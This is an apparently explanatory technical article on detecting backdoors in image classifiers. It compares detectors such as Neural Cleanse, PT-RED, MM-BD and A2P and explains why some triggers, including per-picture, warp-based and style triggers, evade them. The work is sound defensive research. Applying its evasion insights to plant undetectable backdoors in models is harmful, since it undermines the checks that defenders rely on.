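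For each pair of source and target classes, the detector places a small square at a fixed position, optimises only the colours inside it and records the fraction of source pictures that the model then classifies as the target. For 32 × 32 pixel pictures, it repeats this with squares 3 to 7 pixels wide and averages the fractions. A small square should change most predictions to the target only if the pair is backdoored, so the detector flags the model if any pair's average exceeds a threshold.

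The square's position should not matter if the attacker placed the object in different parts of the training pictures, because the network then learns to recognise it anywhere. The square can also be smaller than the object, because part of a trigger often still works. When Xiang and colleagues cropped a tennis-ball trigger to 36% of its size, it still worked 62% of the time, but a butterfly trigger cropped the same way worked only 26%.

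The researchers tried nine attacks with objects such as a rainbow, bullet holes and sunglasses, each with one source class. The detector's highest average was always well above that of the matching clean model, and any threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 would have separated all the backdoored models from the clean ones. Neural Cleanse detected two of the nine attacks, even though the researchers tuned λ separately for each. They used only one backdoored model per attack and found the range of good thresholds on the same models they tested, so the perfect separation is weak evidence of how often the detector would err on new ones.

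This detector could miss a trigger that always appears in the same place. Xiang and colleagues trained a model with the butterfly always in the bottom left corner. The butterfly then worked 99.7% of the time in that corner, 14.4% one column to the right and 4.1% in random positions. A search in the top left corner would presumably miss this backdoor. The bright pixel in the first BadNets experiment also had a fixed position.

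### TABOR, ABS and TND

TABOR uses Neural Cleanse's search but penalizes masks that are overly large or scattered, or that cover important parts of the picture. These penalties should help exclude the odd-looking masks that clean models produce, but they also add assumptions about the trigger. The penalty for covering important parts could rule out a real trigger because, as Xiang and colleagues point out, a pair of glasses sits in the middle of a face, and a sticker may sit in the middle of a stop sign.

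ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) changes the activation of one neuron at a time to find one that pushes many different pictures towards the same class. It then searches for an input pattern that activates this neuron. In the MM-BD paper, Wang and colleagues describe ABS as a detector for patches and blends.

The TrojanNet detector (TND) has two versions. DL-TND, which needs a few clean pictures, computes one perturbation shared by all the pictures and a separate one for each picture. In a backdoored model, both kinds of perturbation should exploit the same shortcut, so DL-TND checks how similar their effects are inside the network. DF-TND, which needs no pictures, adjusts random noise to activate hidden neurons and checks whether this raises one class's score by an unusually large amount.

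### The same models for every detector

Wang and colleagues ran these detectors, except the one for visible objects, on the same CIFAR-10 models. They trained 30 clean models and 30 for each of ten attacks: five triggers, each with one source class and with all nine. The triggers were:

- a chessboard that raises every other pixel by 3/255;
- a single pixel raised by 75/255;
- the BadNets trigger, here a 3 × 3 patch of random noise;
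- a 3 × 3 patch of a single colour;
- a 3 × 3 patch of noise blended in at a ratio of 0.2.

The blend is transparent but covers only nine pixels, so the test does not include a blend over the whole picture. The comparison also includes META, which trains many clean and backdoored models and then trains a second classifier to tell them apart, and MM-BD itself, which looks for a class whose score can exceed all the others by an unusual margin.

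Each cell below gives the detection rate in per cent with one source class, then with nine. A detection counts only if the detector also identifies the correct target class.

| Detector | Chessboard | Single pixel | BadNets patch | One-colour patch | Blended patch | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 67 / 100 | 57 / 37 | 93 / 97 | 90 / 77 | 37 / 33 | 43 |
| TABOR | 70 / 93 | 73 / 93 | 63 / 73 | 27 / 67 | 73 / 87 | 30 |
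| ABS | 27 / 67 | 67 / 80 | 47 / 97 | 73 / 47 | 80 / 90 | 7 |
| META | 77 / 60 | 10 / 7 | 83 / 83 | 30 / 30 | 77 / 87 | 27 |
| TND | 10 / 27 | 47 / 83 | 20 / 33 | 7 / 3 | 40 / 57 | 50 |
| PT-RED | 100 / 97 | 93 / 100 | 23 / 13 | 17 / 23 | 47 / 63 | 23 |
| PT-RED and ABS | 100 / 100 | 93 / 100 | 57 / 97 | 77 / 57 | 87 / 97 | 33 |
| MM-BD | 87 / 90 | 83 / 100 | 90 / 100 | 77 / 100 | 87 / 100 | 13 |

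Neural Cleanse detected nearly all the BadNets patches but only about a third of the blended ones. PT-RED detected nearly all the additive triggers and few of the patches. Three of PT-RED's creators also worked on this comparison, so careless use is unlikely to explain its poor results on patches. Like the hand-designed detectors, META did poorly on a type of trigger it was not designed for. It detected most BadNets and blended patches but hardly any single-pixel triggers.

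The false-alarm rates make some of the good results less impressive. Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 13 of the 30 clean models (43%), though it flagged none in its original evaluation. Its detection rate for chessboards with one source class was 67%, compared with 16% in Xiang and colleagues' earlier test, but that test also had a lower false-alarm rate (16%) and used a trigger less than half as strong.

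A detector can also fail on the triggers it was designed for. On GTSRB, Neural Cleanse detected 90% of the chessboards but only 20% of the one-colour patches. On CIFAR-100, it detected 90% of the one-colour patches. Detection depends on the dataset, the network and the search settings as well as the type of trigger.

There were large differences in running time too. These are averages per model on the same graphics card:

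| Detector | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 308 s | 3.1 hours |
| TABOR | 58 s | 3.0 hours |
| ABS | 50 s | 14 minutes |
| TND | 592 s | 14.9 hours |
| PT-RED | 343 s | not reported |
| MM-BD | 27 s | 8 minutes |

META took 32 hours on CIFAR-10, nearly all of it spent training the example models. A defender could reuse them to check a second model for the same task, but would have to train new ones for a new task.

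### Why Neural Cleanse can find a chessboard and miss a single pixel

Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch, but it detected every chessboard backdoor with nine source classes, even though the chessboard covers the whole picture. This is because it penalises the sum of the mask's values, not the number of pixels the mask covers. The values can be fractions, so a very faint mask over the whole picture can have a small sum.

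On a mid-grey picture of 32 × 32 pixels, a white pattern needs a mask value of about 0.024 to raise a pixel from 0.5 by 3/255. The chessboard raises 512 pixels, so the whole mask totals about 12, less than the 16 of an opaque 4 × 4 patch. On real pictures, the white pattern does not match the chessboard exactly, because it brightens dark pixels more than light ones, while the chessboard adds the same amount to every pixel it raises. The match can still be close enough to set off the backdoor. A blend over the whole picture at a ratio of 0.05 has a mask total of 51, far below the 196 of the largest patch that Neural Cleanse could detect on GTSRB.

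Some triggers have a large ℓ₁ norm even though people hardly notice them. *Pick your Poison* (2023) gives the example of a natural-looking reflection, as if someone had taken the photograph through a window. Its ℓ₁ norm can be so large that Neural Cleanse doesn't flag the trigger even after reconstructing it correctly.

A small total does not guarantee detection either. The blended 3 × 3 patch totals only 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, and a total of about 0.6 is enough to imitate the single pixel on a mid-grey picture. Neural Cleanse still missed most of the blended patches and about half of the single-pixel triggers. These totals are too small to explain the misses, so it is more likely that the search did not find the triggers. According to *Pick your Poison*, the search can get stuck in a local minimum, a solution that no small adjustment improves although a much better one exists elsewhere. Even backdoors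 with ordinary patches can escape detection for this reason.

Neural Cleanse is also sensitive to the weight λ. In their work on visible triggers, Xiang and colleagues found that a poor choice of λ on CIFAR-10 produced either a small mask that redirected too few pictures or a large, scattered mask unrelated to the trigger.

*Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports a highest anomaly index of 0.81 for a CIFAR-10 model with an imperceptible trigger and 1.32 for a clean model, so the backdoored model appeared more normal than the clean one by this measure.

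*DF-LoGiT* (2026) describes a backdoor in a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of small tiles. The backdoor responds only when several features occur together. Neural Cleanse easily found large masks that sent pictures to arbitrary classes, so the real target did not stand out. Restricting the masks to a small area did not help, because the search then found no compact trigger that activated the backdoor.

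### Running several specialists together

If each detector is good at a different type of trigger, a defender could run several and reject a model when any of them flags it. Xiang and colleagues proposed this for PT-RED and their detector for visible objects, which together were meant to cover every trigger an attacker could hope to hide from people. The MM-BD comparison did not include that pair, but it included a similar one, with PT-RED for additive triggers and ABS for patches and blends.

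Averaged over the ten attacks, the combination detected 86% of the backdoored models, compared with 58% for PT-RED alone, 67% for ABS alone and 91% for MM-BD. It detected only 57% for BadNets patches with one source class, because PT-RED and ABS both often missed them.

The combination of PT-RED and ABS also wrongly flagged ten of the 30 clean models (33%), while MM-BD flagged four (13%). With so few models, part of this difference could be chance. The combination's count is also slightly puzzling, because PT-RED alone flagged seven clean models and ABS alone flagged two, so together they should have flagged at most nine.

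Combining detectors raises the false-alarm rate, because a clean model has to pass every test. If five independent detectors each have a 5% false-alarm rate, a clean model would fail at least one test 23% of the time. The defender could make each threshold stricter, but each detector would then miss more backdoors. Combining detectors also adds to the running time. PT-RED and ABS together take about six and a half minutes for a CIFAR-10 model, while MM-BD takes less than half a minute.

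### Triggers that differ from picture to picture

Adding more specialized detectors does not help catch triggers that break an assumption they all share. Neural Cleanse looks for one mask and pattern that work on nearly all pictures, PT-RED looks for one perturbation that works on most pictures of a class, and the detector for visible objects looks for one pattern inside a square. If an attacker computes a different trigger for each picture, there may be no shared pattern for any of them to find.

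The input-aware attack deliberately trains the classifier to ignore triggers made for other pictures. If Neural Cleanse found the exact trigger for one picture, that trigger would fail on most of the others, so the loss would stay high and the search would move on to other triggers. Neural Cleanse would probably need a mask about as large as those for other classes to send 99% of the pictures to the target class. The anomaly index would then be normal, even though the backdoor works almost every time for the attacker.

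WaNet causes a similar problem with a single fixed warp, because the warp's effect on a pixel depends on the picture. Neural Cleanse can only pull a given pixel towards the same colour in every picture, and PT-RED can only add the same amount to it in every picture, so neither can reproduce the warp. If the attacker has also trained the network to ignore randomly altered warps, a defender would have to estimate the warp precisely, which Wang and colleagues consider almost impossible in practice.

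Some attacks use a change in the style of the whole picture as the trigger. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) found that existing inversion methods miss these backdoors because the methods rely on the assumption that the trigger is a static pattern in the pixels.

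## Why can an adversarial perturbation expose a backdoor?

A defender can test for a backdoor without guessing what the trigger looks like. An untargeted attack such as PGD alters images to make the model misclassify them, without assuming a patch, a mask or a target class. The defender then counts how many of the misclassified images the model assigns to each class. If far too many go to one class, a backdoor is a likely explanation.

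### A short route to one class

In a clean model, the easiest mistake to cause depends on the picture. A cat is easily misclassified as a dog, and a car as a truck, so when a defender perturbs pictures from every class, the mistakes spread over many classes. Poisoned training makes the network give a small change, the trigger, more weight than everything else in the picture, so a small change can move almost any picture into the target class.

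Suppose it takes a change of size 3 to make a classifier label a particular cat picture "dog", and a change of size 5 to make it say "aeroplane". With a backdoor that targets "aeroplane", a change of size 2 might be enough to get that label. An untargeted attack tends to find a small change that causes a mistake, so it will now usually produce "aeroplane", and the same will happen with pictures of frogs and trucks. But if the backdoor only reduces the change needed for "aeroplane" to size 4, the attack will still produce "dog", even though the backdoor works for the attacker. The argument therefore depends on the backdoor making "aeroplane" the easiest wrong label to reach, and training does not guarantee this.

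### Where the mistakes land

A2P builds on an experiment by Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Fine-tuning for Backdoor Defense*. They added adversarial perturbations to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and recorded how the model classified them. A clean model's predictions were spread almost evenly, at about 10% per class. With a backdoored model, more than 40% of predictions went to the target class, whichever of the ten classes that was. They saw the same pattern with blended triggers, WaNet's warps and a trigger made of faint stripes.

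They also tested backdoors that move each class to the next one up. Pictures from each class were most often misclassified as the next class, as expected from the argument. However, these mistakes would be spread about evenly across classes when added up over all pictures, so a defender would have to count them separately for each original class.

These results are less useful to a defender who doesn't know the type of backdoor, because Mu and colleagues chose the perturbation settings separately for each type. A follow-up, *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), reports the same skew with Euclidean and ℓ∞ budgets, and with PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack.

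Mu and colleagues found some evidence that these perturbations use the backdoor. They compared the network's features for adversarial pictures and triggered pictures. For the WaNet attack, adversarial pictures made for a clean model were at an average distance of 48.1 from the triggered pictures, while those made for the backdoored model were at 15.9. For the input-aware attack, the distance fell from 40.4 to 28.7. This evidence is limited because any two pictures that the network puts in the same class tend to have similar features, so the perturbations may reach the target class some other way. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, ordinary pictures of the target class lay in the same region as the adversarial and triggered ones.

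Retraining gives better evidence. If adversarial pictures act like triggered ones, then training the model on them with their correct labels should break the link between the trigger and the target class. On GTSRB, Mu and colleagues reduced a blended trigger's success rate from 99.9% to 1.7% this way, while retraining on clean pictures alone left it at 40.1%. Wang and colleagues did a similar test with A2P's probes on CIFAR-10 and included random noise as a control. They used 10% of the training set, altered a fifth of those pictures and retrained for a single pass:

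| Added to the pictures during retraining | BadNets success afterwards | Blend success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.6% | 100% |
| Random noise | 97.7% | 35.6% |
| A2P's probes | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| The attacker's trigger | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Before retraining, the success rates were 99.5% and 100%. The probes removed the backdoors almost as well as the real triggers did, and noise could not, so the probes must have something in common with the triggers.

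The connection also seems to work in reverse. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* that adversarially perturbing an image that already carries the trigger is highly likely to make the classifier assign it to its true class.

Niu and colleagues prove a version of the argument for a linear classifier. The attacker adds a fixed trigger P to ℓ training pictures. The clean pictures occupy only some of the directions in pixel space, the classifier separates them with a margin τ, and the attack has a limited budget. The share of the perturbation's length that points along the trigger is then at least

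(√2 − 1)A / √((√2 − 1)²A² + (A + B)²), where A = ℓ|P|² and B = √2·K / (e^τ + K)

and K is the number of classes. More poisoned pictures or a stronger trigger increase A, and a larger margin reduces B. When A is much larger than B, the bound approaches 0.38, which corresponds to an angle of at most 67.5 degrees between the perturbation and the trigger. A random direction among the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture would typically have a share of about 0.02, so the alignment is no accident. But it is a good deal less than the "very similar" that the paper concludes from it, and real image classifiers are not linear.

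### Universal Soldier: smaller shared patterns

A defender can also look at the size of a perturbation instead of where it leads. Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Soldier*, use universal adversarial perturbations, which work on many pictures at once. They expect the shared pattern to be smaller when it can use a backdoor. Their detector does the following for each class t:

1. It starts with an empty pattern v and goes through about 300 clean pictures.
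2. Whenever the model does not yet assign a picture with v added to class t, it finds the smallest extra change that achieves this and adds it to v.
3. It stops when v sends about 60% of the pictures to t.
4. It splits v into a mask and a pattern, as in Neural Cleanse, and refines both for up to 500 steps. The loss rewards reaching class t, keeping the picture similar to the original and keeping the mask small.

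An outlier test then compares the sizes of these patterns. For one CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor, the target class's pattern had an ℓ₁ size of 4.49, compared with an average of 53.76 for the other classes.

Step 4 resembles Neural Cleanse, except that Xu and colleagues start the search from a pattern that already exploits weaknesses of the model. Neural Cleanse starts from random values, and they show an example in which its search barely changed the random pattern and mostly adjusted the mask.

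Versions of the paper differ in how many models they cover. The version with 240 models reports the results below, plus a smaller test on GTSRB in its appendix:

| Models | Number | Flagged by Universal Soldier | By Neural Cleanse | By TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small patches | 100 | 98 | 93 | 92 |
| Ten ImageNet classes, patches | 45 | 44 | 44 | 40 |
| CIFAR-10, Latent Backdoor (4 × 4 patch) | 15 | 14 | 11 | 11 |
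| CIFAR-10, input-aware | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 65 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GTSRB, small patches | 30 | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| GTSRB, clean | 15 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Excluding GTSRB, Universal Soldier flagged 171 of 175 backdoored models, though the paper's conclusion gives 157 of 160. Its advantage over Neural Cleanse is small for patches, and it did worse on GTSRB. Xu and colleagues attribute the GTSRB result to Universal Soldier having only 300 clean images, fewer than ten per class. Neural Cleanse and TABOR had the whole training set.

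The input-aware result is the most surprising, because the trigger differs for every picture, so a shared pattern should not work well. It is also hard to interpret, because the recovered patterns had an average ℓ₁ size of 0.13, which is less than changing a single value from black to white. Such a small pattern should not change most of the answers of a network that classifies 89% of clean pictures correctly, so the refinement may have shrunk the pattern to almost nothing instead of finding a real shortcut.

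### Attack To Defend: fragile models

Fares and Nandakumar, in *Attack To Defend*, presented at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2024, ignore which class the mistakes fall into. They expect a backdoored model to make more mistakes under attack in general, and they measure this with a sensitivity score:

sensitivity = (accuracy on clean pictures − accuracy under attack) / accuracy on clean pictures

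A model that classifies 90% of clean pictures correctly but only 27% of attacked ones has a sensitivity of 0.7. Dividing the drop in accuracy by the clean accuracy keeps a model from looking robust just because it was already inaccurate on clean pictures.

The defender does not need the suspect model's weights. They train a reference model on a small clean set, 2% of the training data in the experiments, and find the smallest perturbation budget at which PGD fools it almost every time. They then submit these adversarial pictures to the suspect model and flag the model as backdoored if its sensitivity exceeds a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.7. This works only because adversarial pictures made for one network often fool others. In tests with three related architectures, the reference model did not need to have the same architecture as the suspect model. The method needed at least 100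 adversarial pictures to be reliable.

On CIFAR-10, the method correctly classified between 86.6% (blends) and 100% (WaNet and two other attacks) of the clean and backdoored models combined. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.8%. Neural Cleanse scored 66% on the blends and 70% on WaNet. The method's figures are probably optimistic, because Fares and Nandakumar chose the threshold that gave the fewest false alarms, apparently on the models they were testing.

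Some of the figures also contradict each other. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, the paper reports an AUROC of 0.969, but it says the method flagged every backdoored model and no clean one, which would make the AUROC 1.

Fares and Nandakumar also looked for the backdoor route inside the network. In models with a patch backdoor, they listed the 10,000 neurons whose activity changed most when they added the trigger to an image, and the 10,000 that changed most under an adversarial attack on the same image. The two lists overlapped more in backdoored models than in clean ones. This supports the idea that the attack uses the same route as the trigger, although the overlap varied with the architecture and the type of backdoor.

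Since the sensitivity score does not depend on a single target class, it could in principle reveal a backdoor with many targets. But the score also depends on how the model was trained, and adversarial training lowers it.

### Matching the trigger's area and strength

None of these methods deliberately varies where the perturbation goes. Wang and colleagues tested whether location matters before settling on A2P's design. They first attacked whole images with two perturbation budgets. At 8/255, the backdoored model's predictions were skewed towards the target class, while the clean model's predictions showed no obvious skew. At 32/255, the backdoored model misclassified nearly every image, and the skew disappeared.

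The skew probably disappears because such a large perturbation budget makes many wrong classes easy to reach, so the backdoor no longer gives the target class much of an advantage. A fooling rate near 100% would not remove the skew by itself, since every mistake could still go to the target class. The paper does not name the type of backdoor used in this comparison.

The second experiment used ten clean models, ten with BadNets patches and ten with blends, all trained on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues attacked only a square in the bottom right corner, where the BadNets patch also was, and measured the anomaly index:

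| Probe | Blend models | BadNets models |
|---|---|---|
| Budget fixed at 8/255, square grows from 2 × 2 to 32 × 32 | Index rises, easy to detect above 16 × 16 | Index stays fairly low |
| Square fixed at 2 × 2, budget grows from 2/255 to 64/255 | Hard to activate | Index rises with the budget |

The sizes of the changes explain most of this. A blend at transparency 0.95 changes values by at most about 13/255, so a budget of 8/255 comes close to its strength. A 2 × 2 square covers only four of the 1,024 pixels, too few to imitate a pattern that fills the picture. The square suits a white patch better, because the patch can change a dark pixel by the full 255/255, far more than a budget of 8/255 allows. Letting the probe cover the whole picture didn't help, even though that includes the corner with the patch.

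Raising the budget for the whole picture does not work either, because the skew disappears at 32/255. To find a patch, the defender has to raise the budget while shrinking the region, which A2P does in stages.

The probe does not have to match the trigger exactly. The BadNets models began to respond to probes that could change each pixel value by at most a quarter of its range, and PGD chose the colours without knowledge of the patch. However, Wang and colleagues put the probe in the same corner as the patch, whose location a real defender would not know. With only ten models per group, the experiment is better evidence for the general pattern than for any particular limit, such as 16 × 16.

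### Other inputs that activate the same backdoor

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, March 2026) proposes an explanation for why a rough imitation of the trigger can work. The paper's models reduce the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture to 512 features, so many different changes to the pixels must produce nearly the same change in the features. If the backdoor responds to a region of feature space, any change that moves a picture into that region will activate it. The paper calls such changes alternative triggers.

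The backdoor direction, d, is the average features of triggered pictures minus the average features of clean ones, scaled to length 1. In a model with a BadNets backdoor, moving the features of 100 clean pictures along d activated the backdoor well before the features matched those of a triggered picture. The average probability of the target class rose from 7% to about 90% after 60% of the distance to the triggered features, and was close to 100% at the full distance.

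Next they searched for changes to the pixels that have the same effect. Their attack works like PGD but maximises

−cross-entropy(f(x), target) + β⟨φ(x), d⟩

where φ(x) stands for the picture's features, ⟨φ(x), d⟩ measures how far they extend along d, and β sets the weight of this term. With a budget of 32/255, it sent 99.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures to the target class in a BadNets model and 92.4% in an input-aware one. It often still worked after repairs that had stopped the original trigger. One repair method, BAN, cut the success rate of a BadNets patch to 11.7%, but the new attack then succeeded 80.9% of the time. The retraining results of Mu and colleagues may have the same limitation, since they only measured whether the original trigger still worked.

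However, Abad and colleagues did not run their targeted attacks on clean models. With a budget as large as 32/255, a targeted attack might make a model assign most images to any chosen class even without a backdoor. Part of the attacks' success after repair could come from ordinary adversarial weaknesses.

The same paper contradicts the central claim about untargeted attacks. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 over the whole picture, backdoored CIFAR-10 models spread their mistakes over many classes, and the target was among the least common. For WaNet, only 1% of mistakes went to the target class, compared with more than 40% in the experiments of Mu and colleagues. Abad and colleagues explain that an untargeted attack crosses the nearest decision boundary, and that most pictures are not near the backdoor region. A targeted attack with the same budget reached the target class 99% of the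 time in the WaNet model, so the budget was large enough to reach it.

For BadNets this agrees with A2P's second pilot experiment, in which patches hardly responded at 8/255. For blends and warps the results disagree, and differences between the models may explain some of this. Abad and colleagues started from networks already trained on ImageNet, which reached about 79% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94% or more for the models of Mu and colleagues. The WaNet trigger worked only 60% of the time for Abad and colleagues, compared with 99.5% for Mu and colleagues. Abad and colleagues also used the same target class throughout, which could have hidden a skew if that class is naturally hard to reach. A defender who finds no skew at one budget therefore cannot conclude that the model is clean.

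### Clean models with an easy class

A skew can also appear without a backdoor. If many classes share features with one class, perturbations of all kinds may push images into that class. Xu and colleagues distinguish between making a model predict a class by adding the trigger and doing so by adding something typical of the class, such as the wings of an aeroplane. In a test on MNIST without a limit on the mask, their search recovered the trigger for the target class and typical parts of the digits for the other classes.

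On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a trigger can usually alter the prediction with a much smaller change to the image than class features need. Xu and colleagues suggest that on GTSRB, which has 43 classes, some class features are strong enough to do so with a change about as small as a trigger. This would explain why their detector flagged three of the 15 clean GTSRB models and none of the 65 clean CIFAR-10 models. Neural Cleanse, which also compares the sizes of changes, flagged three of the 15 clean GTSRB models too.

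Counting mistakes has a similar problem, as A2P's high thresholds suggest. Wang and colleagues presumably needed them because clean models' mistakes are rarely spread as evenly as the simple argument requires. The backdoor direction that Abad and colleagues use could help distinguish a real backdoor from a class that is merely easy to reach, but computing it requires pictures with the trigger, which the defender does not have.

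## How does an adaptive detector choose where to probe and how hard?

The pilot experiments for A2P showed that no single probe suits both blends and patches. A defender who does not know the trigger therefore has to try several combinations of region and budget, but there are too many to try all of them. A2P tries a sequence of combinations, starting with small changes at every pixel and ending with large changes at a few. At each stage, it uses the model's responses to choose the pixels and the budget.

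### The loop

The defender starts with a set of clean, labelled pictures from every class and then does the following:

1. Probe the whole of each picture with a budget of 4/255, and record the fooling rate as the reference level.
2. Test the model's outputs for the probed pictures. If one class stands out, flag the model and stop.
3. Halve the region. In each picture, keep the half of the pixels where a small change would affect the loss most.
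4. Probe the smaller region. If the fooling rate is well below the reference level, raise the budget and probe again, with at most three tries.
5. Test the outputs again. If no class stands out, go back to step 3, unless the region is now under 3% of the picture. In that case, stop without flagging the model.

Each probe is a PGD attack confined to the region. With a mask m that is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, one step is

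next picture = project(current picture + α × m ⊙ sign(gradient of the loss))

The mask for step 3 comes from the same gradient:

m = 1 at the k pixels with the largest gradients, and 0 elsewhere

where k is half the previous number of pixels. The budget B for the new region should satisfy

fooling rate(m, B) ≈ fooling rate(whole picture, 4/255)

The outlier test uses the softmax outputs for the probed pictures instead of counting the predicted classes. If the model gives a probed picture a probability of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.4 for "aeroplane", both classes receive part of the score. A2P then adds up the scores for each class and computes the anomaly index from the totals.

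A2P can test a model up to seven times on 32 × 32 images, and it flags the model if any test finds an outlier. If each test had a 2% chance of wrongly flagging a clean model and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be about 13%. The real increase is probably smaller because all the tests use the same model and images, but it is still a reason to set the threshold higher than for a detector that tests once.

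### Seven stages on a 32 × 32 picture

For a picture of 32 × 32 pixels, the regions contain 1,024, 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 16 pixels. The 32-pixel region covers 3.1% of the picture, just above the limit, so the loop continues to the 16-pixel region, which covers 1.6%, and ends there. Sixteen pixels is also the area of a 4 × 4 patch, although the pixels that A2P keeps need not be next to each other.

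This example of a budget update uses invented values. The first probe fools the model on 92% of the pictures, and no class stands out. A2P keeps 512 pixels in each picture and probes them with the old budget of 4/255, which gives a fooling rate of 81%. It raises the budget to 5/255 and gets 87%, then to 6/255 and gets 91%. This is close to the first probe's 92%, so A2P tests the outputs again.

Suppose that at 64 pixels, the third try still gives only 70%. A2P then tests the outputs it has and moves on to 32 pixels instead of raising the budget again. The limit on tries controls the running time but may leave some later probes weaker than the first.

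### Why keep the fooling rate steady?

When a probe fails to change the model's prediction, the model still gives the picture's correct class. The defender has the same number of pictures from each class, so these correct predictions add about equally to every class's count and hide the skew.

For example, suppose a detector probes 40 pictures from each of ten classes, and half of all mistakes go to the target class while the rest are spread evenly. With a fooling rate of 90%, the model assigns 184 of the 400 pictures to the target and 24 to each other class. With a fooling rate of 20%, it assigns 72 to the target and about 36 to each other class. The mistakes are equally skewed in both cases, but the skew is harder to see in the second. *Adaptive Perturbation Generation for Multiple Backdoors Detection*, the first version of the A2P paper, adds that some pictures are easy to misclassify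 with or without a backdoor. If the probe fools the model on only a few pictures, they are probably these easy ones, and their mistakes are of little use for detecting the backdoor.

Using a very large budget from the start would avoid this problem but make many wrong classes reachable. A2P therefore uses the reference level to keep the budget from being too low or too high, raising it only until the smaller probe is about as effective as the first one.

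How much larger should the budget be when the region shrinks? Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) studied this in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, using randomly chosen parts of a picture. A linear classifier with two classes shows the principle. Its score is w·x + b, and the sign of the score decides the class. If an attacker may change each value in a region by at most ε, the largest possible change to the score is

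ε × (sum of |wᵢ| over the region)

A random half of the values contains about half of this sum, so the attacker needs twice the budget for the same effect. Godfrey and colleagues tested the rule with PGD on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. When they plotted the fooling rate against the budget multiplied by the share of values the attack could change, the curves for different shares nearly coincided.

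By this rule, A2P would have to double its budget at every halving. Six doublings take 4/255 to 256/255, just over the full range of a pixel. But A2P keeps the pixels with the largest gradients, which contribute more than their share of the sum. The last column below assumes that the gradients follow a normal distribution and that the model is roughly linear. Both columns are calculations, not budgets that Wang and colleagues reported:

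| Pixels in the region | Share of the picture | Budget for random pixels | Budget for the largest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 100% | 4/255 | 4/255 |
| 512 | 50% | 8/255 | 5/255 |
| 256 | 25% | 16/255 | 8/255 |
| 128 | 12.5% | 32/255 | 13/255 |
| 64 | 6.3% | 64/255 | 23/255 |
| 32 | 3.1% | 128/255 | 41/255 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 256/255 | 74/255 |

Real networks do not follow either column exactly. Godfrey and colleagues found that the fooling rate dropped significantly only when the attack could change fewer than about 10% of the values. If the first probe is already stronger than necessary, the early halvings may need little or no increase. A fixed schedule cannot account for this, but A2P measures the fooling rate at each stage and adjusts.

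### From box to sparse

Wang and colleagues call this schedule "box-to-sparsity". An ℓ∞ budget lets each pixel's value change within a fixed interval around the original. For two pixels, these intervals form a square around the original image, and for many, a high-dimensional box. The paper uses the term "box constraint" for the ℓ₂ norm, but its equation for the probe uses ℓ∞, the norm that gives a box.

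A2P's early stages resemble a faint blend spread over many pixels, and its last stages resemble a small patch, in which a few pixels can each change a lot. If the per-pixel budget doubles each time the number of pixels halves, the largest possible total change stays at about 16, because 1,024 × 4/255 equals 16 × 256/255. An opaque 4 × 4 patch can also change a greyscale image by at most 16.

This path leaves out many combinations. For example, A2P never tries a budget above 4/255 over the whole picture, although a blend at transparency 0.9 can change a pixel by about 25/255. A 14 × 14 opaque patch covers 196 pixels, which falls between the stages with 256 and 128 pixels. According to the table, the budgets at those stages would be between 8/255 and 32/255, much less than the change such a patch can make.

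The probe can therefore be far weaker than the trigger. A2P depends on the model responding to a faint or partial imitation, as patch models did in the pilot experiments. It would probably miss a backdoor that activates only when most of the original trigger is present at nearly full strength, at least if the trigger is large.

### What "attention" means here

Wang and colleagues call their pixel selection attention-guided. They use "attention" to mean the gradient of the loss at each pixel, which PGD also uses to decide which way to change that pixel's value. Each picture has its own mask, so A2P may keep pixels around the ears in one picture of a cat and pixels in the background of another.

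In vision transformers, "attention" refers instead to weights that determine how much each tile of the picture contributes to the network's processing of the others. A2P does not use these weights and needs only gradients, which any ordinary neural network provides.

As evidence that triggers attract attention, the A2P paper shows pictures made with a third method, Grad-CAM. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Grad-CAM* to show which parts of a picture support a particular class. The last convolutional layer of a network produces a stack of small grids, called feature maps, and each of them responds to a different kind of feature. To explain a class c, Grad-CAM does the following:

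1. It computes the gradient of the logit for c at every position in every feature map.
2. It averages these gradients over each map to get a weight, which says how much that map supports c.
3. It adds up the maps, multiplied by their weights, and sets negative values to zero.

The result is a coarse heat map, which Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge to the size of the picture. For the networks they mainly studied, the map has 14 × 14 cells. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for each class covers the matching animal. Methods that trace gradients back to individual pixels show much finer detail, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that these methods produced nearly identical maps for different classes.

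The evidence for A2P's region selection comes from a different kind of map than the one A2P uses. Grad-CAM shows a broad area that supports one chosen class, while the gradient of the loss gives a value for each pixel and mixes the effects of several classes.

### Can attention find a trigger that is not in the picture?

The Grad-CAM pictures in the A2P paper have a more serious limitation, because they show images that already carry a trigger, and a backdoored model responds to the trigger as expected. The defender has only clean images and needs to know whether the model is unusually sensitive to the place where the trigger would go.

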